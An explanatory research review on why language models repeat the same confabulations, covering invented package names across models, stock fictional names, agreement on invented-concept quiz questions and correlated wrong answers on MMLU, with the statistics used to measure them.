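# Why language models converge on the same confabulations, and what that implies

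## What a repeated confabulation is and how repetition is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes invent things and state them as fact. They recommend software packages and quote experts that never existed. Many of these inventions recur, even though there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same set of nearly 40,000 programming questions to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, then checked the packages they named against the official registries. All five models had 104 invented names in common.

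Whether 104 is surprising depends on how a model produces a name and how often unrelated invented names would match by chance.

### How a model produces a name

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling procedure then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A three-token name therefore takes three draws. If its tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, each given the ones before, the model produces the whole name in 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486 of runs, or about half. The model does not look the name up unless a developer has connected it to a search tool or a registry. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, calls false output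 "a natural result of the way generative models are designed".

Temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token. A model at that setting will repeat its inventions almost automatically, so a test of repetition is much more informative when the sampler has a real chance of picking something else.

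The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next token well across a very large corpus, much of it public text that rival companies also collect. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using example answers, human preferences and reward signals so that the model behaves like an assistant. It can also narrow the model's output to a few of many acceptable options, which researchers call mode collapse. A user can change the temperature with each request but can't change the weights.

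### What counts as a confabulation

A confabulation is a fluent, specific statement that a model presents as fact without any real basis. The more common word is "hallucination", which researchers use more broadly. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with that word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Most of the papers did not distinguish hallucinations from cases where the model admits that it is unsure.

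The case against the word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a language model has no senses. In clinical use, a confabulation is a false memory that fills a gap without any intent to deceive. Patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome produce confabulations and typically believe them, according to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects that "confabulation" still presumes an agent with some stance towards the truth, and in one survey of researchers about 40% preferred "fabrication". All three words have psychological connotations, but "confabulation" implies filling a gap, which seems closer to what a next-token predictor does when its training offers no fact to reproduce.

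Two papers, both co-written by Yarin Gal of Oxford, define "confabulation" in nearly opposite ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the word only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the sampler's random seed. Kim and colleagues (2026) use it for a confident error that no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting corrects. If some rephrasing does bring out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion".

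| Answers over many runs and phrasings | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Various wrong answers, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

The first definition would exclude a fabricated claim that appears in ten runs out of ten. It is cleaner to define a confabulation only as a false claim presented confidently, and to measure separately how often it recurs.

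### False claims, fiction and wrong choices

If a programmer asks how to read an unusual file format, a language model might tell her to install a package that does not exist. This false claim of existence is the core case of confabulation. When a novelist asks for a volcano scientist and gets Dr. Elena Vasquez, the model asserts nothing, because the prompt asked for an invented character. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, build a benchmark around whether the prompt calls for the invention. They criticize ordinary creativity tests for giving a workable improvised repair the same credit as a fabricated software command, because both are equally far from the common answer.

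In a multiple-choice exam, the model selects a wrong answer written by the examiner instead of inventing one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This agreement is strikingly high, but it is partly due to how tempting the examiner made that option, so such results are only indirect evidence about invented names.

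A fictional name becomes a false claim when someone publishes it as fact. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *The Ghost Couple* that several versions of Claude default to the name Elena Vasquez when a prompt asks for a fictional expert. In January 2026, a fake news article quoted a "Dr. Elena Vasquez" as executive director of a Minnesota hospital that does not appear on the map, according to Malashenko (2026) in *Fact Check*. Later that year, the same name appeared as founder and lead methodologist of a company selling medical research reviews. Reporters for 404 Media found no trace of her or of seven colleagues on the same page, as described in *Company Offering '100% Human-Written, Never AI' Medical Research Is Entirely AI*. The company deleted her entry after the story ran, according to 404 Media's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*.

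Real people called Elena Vasquez certainly exist, so the name alone proves little. These cases are recognizable because no real person matches the combination of name, post and institution. It is also unclear what the publishers typed, and they may have asked the model for a character or for a fake. Either way, the page then appears in search results, and perhaps in future training data, with nothing to mark it as fiction.

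### Repetition within a model, convergence between models

A confabulation can be repeated in two ways. In within-model repetition, one model produces the same invention in separate runs of a prompt. In cross-model convergence, separately trained models produce the same invention more often than they would by chance. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended answers from more than 70 models, calls these "intra-model repetition" and "inter-model homogeneity".

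Each language model repeats its own stock names, but different models mostly don't converge on the same ones. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93% of responses when asked for a fictional expert, while Claude's most common name was Vasquez and GPT's was Elara Voss.

Two models can also converge on the same confabulations even if neither repeats itself often. Suppose both draw their wrong answers evenly from the same hundred names, out of a million equally plausible ones. When a user reruns the prompt, either model will repeat its previous answer only 1% of the time. Yet after a thousand draws each, both models will almost certainly have produced all hundred names, and their lists will be identical. The 104 shared package names are likewise evidence only of convergence, because Churilov took one sample per question from each model. That leaves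 open how often any model would repeat a name if asked again.

### Four measures

The simplest measure of repetition is the share of inventions that reappear when the experimenter reruns the prompt n times. Figures for the same model can differ greatly depending on whether a study counts inventions that reappear at least once or only those that reappear in every rerun. An invention with a probability of 0.1 per run has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten reruns (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while one with a probability of 0.9 has only a 35% chance of appearing in all ten (0.9¹⁰). The inventions tested are also skewed toward likely ones, because an invention has to appear once before anyone can test it. A related measure, self-consistency, is the share of a model's samples that give its most common answer. If 45 of 50 samples give the same answer, self-consistency is 0.9.

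Collision probability is the chance that two random draws match, calculated by summing the squared frequencies of the names. If five of a model's ten characters are called Elara, three are called Elias, and the other two have names of their own, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36. That figure is too high for such a small sample because it includes the chance of drawing the same character twice. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore uses the corrected form Σc(c − 1) / N(N − 1), where c is the count for each name and N is the total. In this example it gives 26/90, or 0.29. The paper reports an average of 7.3% across stories from 20 models, about the same as if 14 names were equally common.

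The same idea extends to two models by multiplying each name's frequency in one by its frequency in the other and adding up the products. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the result can never exceed the geometric mean of the two models' own collision probabilities. Two models that each repeat themselves 1% of the time can match each other on at most 1% of single draws, however similar their training. Frequent agreement on single answers therefore requires repetition in at least one of the models, but two models can agree more often than chance, or produce long lists that overlap, without either repeating itself often.

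For lists, the usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. In the package study, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of 1,005 distinct invented names, which gives 0.342. This figure understates the overlap. The two lists had 1,349 entries between them (1,005 plus the 344 that appear twice), or about 675 each on average, and 344 is 51% of that. Jaccard similarity also doesn't reflect how often a model produced each name or which question prompted it, and it cannot come near 1 when one list is much longer than the other.

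A fourth measure, for multiple-choice tests, is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It excludes questions that either model answered correctly, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

### What chance would produce

These figures mean little without a chance baseline, the rate at which two models would agree if their wrong answers were unrelated. A four-option question has three wrong options, so a second model choosing among them at random will match the first model's wrong answer one time in three. With k options the rate is 1/(k − 1). In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions and found 60% agreement, against a baseline of 33%. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, 349 models agreed 42.3% of the time, against a baseline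 of 12.7%. The second rate is lower, but it is about 3.3 times its baseline, compared with about 1.8 times for the first.

The flat baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true. If 70% of wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last, two models with nothing else in common will agree 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time when both are wrong. Preferences for certain answer positions have a similar effect. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the order of the options and found that part of one model's apparent certainty came from such a preference.

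Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how often two models give the same wrong answer in cases where at least one of them is wrong. They correct for tempting options by using all the other models in their sample to estimate how tempting each option is. Suppose each model is wrong on 40% of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.16/0.64 = 25% of the cases where at least one is wrong. If wrong answers from other models match half the time, the expected rate of shared wrong answers is 12.5%. An observed rate of 20% then gives a corrected score of (0.20 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), or about 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

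This is the right correction for choosing two models to check each other. It is less suitable for studying why models converge, because it subtracts cases where every model tends to pick the same wrong option, which are themselves examples of convergence.

This problem is harder to handle with open-ended answers. *Artificial Hivemind* reported strong similarity between models' responses. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued that comparing these with responses to unrelated prompts set too low a bar, since any two answers to the same question will resemble each other more than answers to different questions. Their stricter test removed much of the original effect, but some excess similarity remained.

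Invented titles are much less likely to match by chance, because there is no list of options to choose from. If a title has five slots with twenty equally plausible words for each, two independent inventions would match once in 3.2 million tries. Real titles are more formulaic, and if the words in each slot matched 30% of the time, the rate would rise to about one in 400. The estimate varies by a factor of thousands depending on the assumptions, but even the higher rate is far below one in three. The rate for package names probably falls somewhere in between, since they are short and often contain words from the question.

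## Invented software packages that recur across runs and models

Much of the best evidence on repeated confabulation comes from software packages, because anyone can check whether a package exists, while nobody keeps a comparable list of every expert or quotation. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers download by name from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. No two projects on PyPI can share a name, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, so a lookup returns either one project or an error.

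In one of Churilov's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loaded three packages from OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software. One of them, `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, does not exist, though its name resembles the real `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http` on the next line. Researchers withhold most invented names because an attacker could register one and wait for programmers to install it. This one is safe to print because only the OpenTelemetry project can publish under the `@opentelemetry` prefix.

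### Import names and package names

A name can be missing from the registry and still be correct. In Python, `pip install` takes the name of a package on PyPI, while an `import` line takes the name of a module inside the installed package. The two names usually match, as with `numpy`, but nothing enforces this (Python Packaging User Guide, *Distribution package vs. import package*). For example, programmers install the image library Pillow under that name but import it as `PIL`. Pillow began as a fork (an independently developed copy) of an older library, PIL, and its developers kept the import name so that existing users could switch easily.

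A researcher who looks up every imported name on PyPI will therefore mistake some correct code for confabulation. The same mistake can happen with standard-library modules, which come with the language and need no package. In tests of eight models, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that counting these modules as inventions would raise the measured rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. The result also depends on when the researcher checks, because someone may register a name after a model has invented it, and registries delete malicious packages that a model may have seen in training.

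### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and several sizes of the open models CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. Each model answered 19,200 programming prompts in Python, and 14 of them also answered 19,200 in JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total. About half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. The language model Llama 2 wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

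The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers rather than from import lines. They then asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original problem. The models named packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 cases (19.7%), the name was invented, meaning it was absent from the registry for the language in the prompt. These cases included 205,474 distinct names, so an invented name came up about twice on average. The rate of invention ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.71% for the smallest CodeLlama in JavaScript. Of the distinct names invented for Python, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages.

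Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The repetition test is less dated. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ran each one ten more times and counted how often the same name came back. Of the names, 43% came back all ten times, 39% never did, and only 18% came back between one and nine times.

That pattern rules out a single typical rate of recurrence. Invented names came back in about half of the reruns on average, but hardly any individual name had a rate near that average. If every name had a 50% chance of appearing in each rerun, only about one in 500 would appear in all of them or none. Some inventions are therefore close to being the model's fixed answer to a prompt, while others are unlikely outputs that the model may not repeat for a long time.

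The sampling settings may explain part of the peak at ten. In their main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 when a model wrote code but only 0.01 when it listed packages, which leaves almost no randomness. If the repetition test used the same settings, a model that received an unchanged question would have given nearly the same list every time. Some of the names that never recurred may come from lists requested for code that the model wrote differently on the next run. The share of names that recur every time could well be lower than 43% under ordinary chat settings.

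Random sampling explains some invented names, but for many prompts the invented name is the model's most probable answer, and the sampling settings can't explain why. The invention rates of OpenAI's models rose only slightly between temperature 0 and temperature 1. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* similarly reports that 19.3% of the Python packages were inventions when the sampler always took the most likely token, compared with 24.7% under ordinary sampling.

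These stable answers mostly differ from model to model. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that 81% of the distinct invented names each came from a single model. This surprised them because the sample included three GPT models, four versions of CodeLlama and three of DeepSeek, and models from one family presumably learn from much the same data.

The 81% probably overstates how different the models are. It is a count of distinct names, so a name that turned up once has the same weight as one that turned up in hundreds of answers. Rare names often appear in one model's answers and not another's just by chance. Suppose a name has a 10% chance of appearing in a model's whole test. In two runs of the same model, it would appear in both 1% of the time and in at least one 19% of the time, so the two runs would share only about one in 19 of such names.

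### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. It gives two rates for each model, because a model that often refuses or returns no usable code has fewer chances to invent a package.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invention | Refusals |
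|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, since it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts.

All five rates per mention fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 average for commercial models, 5.2%. The open models of 2024 averaged 21.7%, but DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model here, has a rate similar to those of the commercial models. Every model now invents more packages in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

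Churilov's results are only roughly comparable with those from 2024, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines in the answers, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for lists of packages. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would tend to lower their rates of invented packages.

The five models invented 2,282 distinct package names between them. The Jaccard similarity of two models' lists averaged 0.219. For lists of equal length, that means about 36% of each model's invented names also appear on the other's list, so most inventions are still model-specific.

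Models from the same company don't seem more likely to invent the same packages. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similarity of 0.176, almost the lowest of the ten pairs, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, 0.342. The low Claude score agrees with what Spracklen and colleagues saw within model families, and suggests that the errors of Haiku, the smaller model, are not just a subset of Sonnet's.

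The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5% of the distinct names. Another 128 came from exactly four models, and the remaining 2,050, or 90%, came from three or fewer.

Even so, 104 shared names are far more than chance would produce. If the 2,282 names were the only plausible inventions, which is a generous assumption, and each model picked about 700 of them at random, all five lists would have about six names in common. With a pool of 10,000 plausible names, all five would almost never share even one.

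This calculation rules out unrelated errors, but the prompts could still have led the models to the same names. Some of the generated prompts name the library to use, such as one that asks for code that "imports the PyGlove library". If a prompt refers to a library by an informal name, all five models might try to install it under that name. The generated prompts did produce invented packages more often than the Stack Overflow questions, in roughly 5% of mentions compared with 2–3%. Rephrasing the prompts without the library names would test this, by showing how many of the shared inventions still appear.

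The shared names, which all four companies' models produced, are a small minority of the list but account for 42% of the times that any of the five models mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). On average, each shared name came up 26 times, while each of the others came up fewer than twice.

The set of 104 is also a minimum for these prompts, because Churilov sampled each answer only once. Further runs would add names to each model's list without removing any, so the number shared by all five could only stay the same or grow. It is unknown how much it would grow, or how much two complete runs of one model would overlap. Without the overlap figure, it is hard to tell how far a similarity of 0.219 falls short of the practical maximum.

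### Why 127 shared names became 104

Earlier versions of the paper reported 127 shared names, but the same method applied to the stored data gave 139. Churilov had also compared the names with fixed lists of packages from 2025 and counted the import names of real packages as inventions.

For version 4, he checked each name against the live registries. He used two lookup methods per registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if every lookup failed. A name counts as invented if the package didn't exist when the model wrote it, so the inventions include 25 names that somebody registered later.

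The new check removed 35 of the 139 names. Of those 35, 26 came only from correct import lines and five belonged to packages that already existed. One was an extraction error, and Churilov couldn't settle the status of the other three. Each model's invention rate also fell by about a fifth.

The import mistake distorted the shared set much more than the full list. Import names of real packages made up about 2% of the supposed Python inventions in the full list (54 of 2,299), but 21% of the Python names in the shared set (26 of 121). All five models have learned the correct import names of popular libraries, so nearly half of the 54 false alarms came from every model.

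The same thing can happen in any study of shared errors. Models agree most readily when they are right, so a correct answer wrongly marked as an error is especially likely to show up as a shared error. A few such mistakes can make models seem to converge much more than they do. Some may remain in the 104, because the table Churilov used to match import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common names. He expects the rarer mismatches to be mostly among names that few models produce.

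### How close the shared names are to real ones

Of the 104 shared names, 54 would match a registered package if a single character were added, deleted or replaced. These 54 names account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions of shared names, or 58%.

Four more names, with 148 mentions, use the prefix of the web framework Ember. Names like `@ember/service` refer to real parts of Ember that its developers ship only inside the main package. As with OpenTelemetry, no outsider can publish under the prefix. The other 46 names fit neither description.

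An invented name that is one edit from a real package's name is weaker evidence that the model misremembered the real name than it sounds. PyPI has about 857,000 registered names and npm about 4.2 million, so a short invented name can easily be one edit from a real one by chance. Churilov originally counted names within two edits, but dropped that threshold because 81 of the 104 names would pass it.

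Still, the 2024 inventions were much further from real packages. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 13.4% of distinct invented Python names were within two edits of a real one, while 48.6% were six or more edits away. PyPI has grown by about half since then, which brings every possible name a little closer to a real one, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap. The gap also doesn't seem to come from models reproducing the names of packages since deleted from the registry, which made up only 0.17% of the 2024 names.

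### Module names and other inventions in Rust

The programming language Rust allows a more direct comparison between confusions of real names and other inventions. Rust packages are called crates, and each crate contains modules, which are named sections of code. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 coding tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' code contained 48,494 references to crates, and 22.23% of them matched no known crate.

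Nearly half of these unmatched references (45.47%) used the name of a real module as if it were a separate crate. The average Jaccard similarity between two models was about 0.44 for these module names and about 0.16 for the other unmatched names. Of the distinct module names, 55% appeared in the output of at least two models, compared with 25% of the other names. Neither type of error would install anything by itself, because a Rust project downloads a crate only if the programmer also lists it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`.

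The figure of 0.44 may include a good deal of correct code. Zheng and colleagues interpret these cases as references to modules that the code failed to import. But a Rust programmer can import a standard-library module once and then use its short name throughout the file, and the researchers' parser treats that name as a possible crate when it begins a path. They describe no check for an earlier import line, and they acknowledge that the parser can mistake other identifiers for crates.

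Some of the results look more like parsing errors than confabulations. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are standard Rust types with a stray letter "t" in front, which could easily be left over from a tab character. The rate also barely changed with model size. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder scored 20.4% with half a billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion. Temperature had no significant effect either. Zheng and colleagues suggest that all the models have seen too little Rust for size to help. The similar rates would also make sense if the parser was often counting an ordinary feature of Rust code as invented names.

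Miscounted code of this kind would probably raise the overlap between models, as it did in the early versions of Churilov's paper. If so, 0.16 is, if anything, too high for names the models really invented, and it is already lower than the average in Churilov's study. Of the non-module names, 75% appeared in only one model's output, close to the 81% that Spracklen and colleagues found across 16 models.

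## Agreement between models on made-up questions and wrong answers

Two models share an invented package name only if each produces it from scratch, and most names aren't shared. Models agree much more often when they choose from a short list of options, even if the question is about something that doesn't exist.

### Questions about invented concepts

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had one model write a multiple-choice question about a concept it had made up and mark one of four options as correct. A second model then answered the question in a separate session. The marked option is correct only because the first model chose it. Random guessing would match it 25% of the time.

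The experiment covered 13 models: four GPT models, four versions of Claude, three Mistral models and two sizes of Llama 3. Each wrote 20 direct questions and 20 context questions on each of 17 college subjects, 8,840 in all. For a direct question, the model invented the concept and the question in one step. For a context question, it first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept, then a question answerable from that paragraph. The answering model never saw the paragraph. All 13 models answered all the questions, including their own, at temperature 0 and with the options shuffled.

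The models' answers matched the marked option 54% of the time on direct questions and 86% on context questions. All 169 pairings of question-writing and answering models did better than chance. On direct questions, models did best when they or a model from the same family had written the question, but this advantage mostly disappeared on context questions.

These rates leave out refusals. Excluding them could inflate the rates if models mainly refused questions they would have got wrong. That can't be the main explanation for the rates, because GPT-3.5 answered every question and still matched 50% and 85% of the time.

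The newest of the 13 models dates from June 2024. There seems to be no published replication on later models, so it is unknown whether current ones would agree as often.

### A sample question

One of the context questions, by Llama 3 8B, concerns the "Fractal Permeability of Quark Nodes", or FPQN. It presents FPQN as a basic property in the physics of quarks and mentions a recent study, also invented, in which FPQN was directly proportional to the square of a particle's angular momentum. It then asks how FPQN relates to the energy density of a particle and its antiparticle. The options are:

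- A: directly proportional
- B: independent
- C: inversely proportional
- D: inversely proportional to the square of the energy density

Zhou and colleagues mark A as the answer. Someone who knows that FPQN is nonsense could still guess A, because the question uses the phrase "directly proportional" and only A repeats it. Direct proportion is also the simplest relationship among the options.

Another common exam trick is to pick the option that most resembles the others, on the assumption that the wrong options are variations on the right one. Here that would lead to C, which differs from A by one word and from D by three. A model that chooses A must therefore weigh some cues more heavily than others, but it doesn't need any idea of what FPQN might be.

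### Tests of simple explanations

Zhou and colleagues checked whether a few simple strategies could account for the agreement.

| Method of answering | Direct questions | Context questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Three human guessers | 35% | 55% |
| Option with the lowest perplexity | 32–34% | 49–56% |
| Five models from before ChatGPT | 23–27% | 24–30% |
| Two newer models without post-training | 48% | 82% |
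| The 13 chat models | 54% | 86% |

The human guessers were three of the researchers, who attempted 340 questions without knowing which were direct and which were context questions. They noticed several cues. One question was about a company suffering from "Flibulation", and only the right option used that word. Another was about "nucleocytokinesis", and only one option contained a related word, "cytoplasm". Wrong options also sometimes sounded more negative than the description of the concept.

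The test was small, with a margin of error of about seven points on each score, and the three participants were not experts in most of the subjects. But they scored 20 points higher on context questions, even though they couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart. At least part of the models' jump from 54% to 86% must therefore come from the wording of the questions, which people can also use.

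Option length is one such cue. For most of the models that wrote context questions, the marked option was the longest of the four more than half the time. Always picking the longest option would therefore score above 50% on these questions, though still far below 86%. On direct questions, it would barely beat chance.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. If the model gives the n tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a product of 1/64 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been chosen from four equally likely ones.

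The researchers gave four open models each question without its options, then calculated the perplexity of each option as a reply. If the models shared an idea of the invented concept, the marked option should often have the lowest perplexity. It did so only about as often as the human guessers picked it. The models choose the marked option much more often when they can compare the options, which suggests that much of the agreement depends on the list. Perplexity is a crude test, however, because common phrases tend to have low perplexity whether or not they suit the question.

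The order of the options had little effect. Restoring the author's original order raised agreement by about three points on direct questions, and by about ten for some models answering their own questions. The researchers had shuffled the options for the main results, so a shared habit of putting the right answer in a particular place can't explain them. Rewording the instructions or asking for step-by-step reasoning also made little difference.

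### Longer texts and older models

When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models matched its later answers more often than its earlier ones. They also matched its answers more often on longer questions than on shorter ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model's text becomes more predictable to other models as it goes on, which would explain why answers to context questions are easier to match than answers to direct ones.

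A longer question also has more words for the option marked correct to repeat. In the series of five, that option did not become more likely to be the longest, so option length doesn't explain that increase. The researchers did not run a similar check for repeated wording, and they acknowledge that their results on question length are only correlations.

An experiment with fiction suggests that writing more text first is not enough by itself. The models wrote questions about the details of invented stories, either directly or after writing the story. The match rate was 54% for the direct questions and only 58% for those written after a story. If extra text alone produced the 86%, a several-paragraph story should have helped at least as much as a single textbook paragraph. One question asked what message was hidden in an antique locket, and the marked answer was a secret code. Models can agree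 on an answer like that because it is a familiar plot device.

The older models in the table, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, scored close to chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, newer models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored far higher even before post-training, so neither size nor post-training can be the main cause. Zhou and colleagues think pretraining data is the most likely cause, because newer models learn from much larger and heavily overlapping collections of text. The models are unlikely to have memorized the concepts themselves, since Google searches for over 90% of them found nothing relevant.

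The older models' scores may simply reflect a failure to learn how multiple-choice questions work. A model with that problem will score about 25% whatever else it has learned. In *ADAGE* (2026), a benchmark of analogies between proverbs, Google's very small model Gemma 3 270M chose option D 89.6% of the time. If GPT-NeoX had a similar problem, its score would not show whether it shares anything with newer models. Zhou and colleagues could check this by running the perplexity test on the older models, since that test does not require choosing a letter.

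### Cues in the options

The most useful missing test would show a model the four options without the question. If the model still found the marked answer, it would be relying on how the author writes right and wrong options. Models are surprisingly good at this on ordinary exams. In 11 of 12 tests in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that saw only the options did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Their best score, 58.5%, was on HellaSwag, the only dataset in which people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on ten-option questions about images when the model saw neither the image nor the question.

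A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question may be reasoning sensibly rather than using a trick. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flawed exam questions, gives the example of a list containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the missing question is probably about recycling and answer that.

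Models can also strongly favour some options when they have no basis for an answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too, leaving only the options, its choices were still very uneven, though the most common choice sometimes changed.

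In *Shared Imagination*, one model wrote all four options, with one intended as correct. The intended answer could therefore stand out in many small ways, and a model could combine these cues to reach 86% even if each cue alone would fall well short. If this explains the agreement, it would still show that models from different companies write and read exam questions in similar ways, but it would be much weaker evidence that two models would independently invent the same facts about FPQN.

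Zhou and colleagues also had four GPT models answer without seeing the options. GPT-4o, one of the four, then compared each answer with the options and scored it from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a match with the marked option and 50 a match with a wrong one. The average was 40 for direct questions and 61 for context questions. An average of 61 requires at least 22% of the answers to score above 50, so some answers to context questions came close to the marked option even though the models hadn't seen it. It is hard to say how many would do so by chance, because the study didn't compare them with unrelated answers and some questions have few plausible answers. For example, almost any model asked about FPQN and energy density will say that one rises or falls with the other.

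The forced choice also exaggerates how readily models would present these inventions as fact. When the researchers added a fifth option, that the concept does not exist, models chose it for 59% of direct questions and 28% of context questions. When asked whether the invented paragraphs described real concepts, the models answered no 55% of the time. *PhantomBench* (2026) found a similar gap with different models, which accepted a non-existent concept as real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed.

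### Shared errors on real exams

Real exam questions have an answer key, so researchers can measure agreement among wrong answers alone. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues used results from two public leaderboards based on MMLU, a large exam covering subjects from law to astronomy. Stanford's HELM had 71 models, mostly from large companies, and 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

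When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. A few closely related models don't explain these rates, because 97.5% of pairs on HELM and every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance. The closest agreement was between a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two, but agreement that close looks more like a shared underlying model than convergence.

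After the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy, having the same developer raised agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, where the researchers also had data on architecture, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. These effects are small compared with the agreement between models that share neither a developer nor a base architecture.

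Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM than on Hugging Face. For HELM, the fitted equation predicts that two models from different companies would agree on about 74% of their shared errors if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but on only 52% if both were one standard deviation less accurate. The corresponding figures for Hugging Face are 45% and 39%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that includes the probability a model gives to each option.

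This trend could mean that better models are becoming more alike, but mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions, those questions could make up at most 6% of the recorded errors of a model scored wrong on half the questions, but up to 30% for a model scored wrong on a tenth of them. Accurate models would agree on these "errors" because they had all found the right answer. Churilov's list of shared package names had the same problem when it included correct import names. Kim and colleagues mention a related limitation, which is that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and better models may choose them more often.

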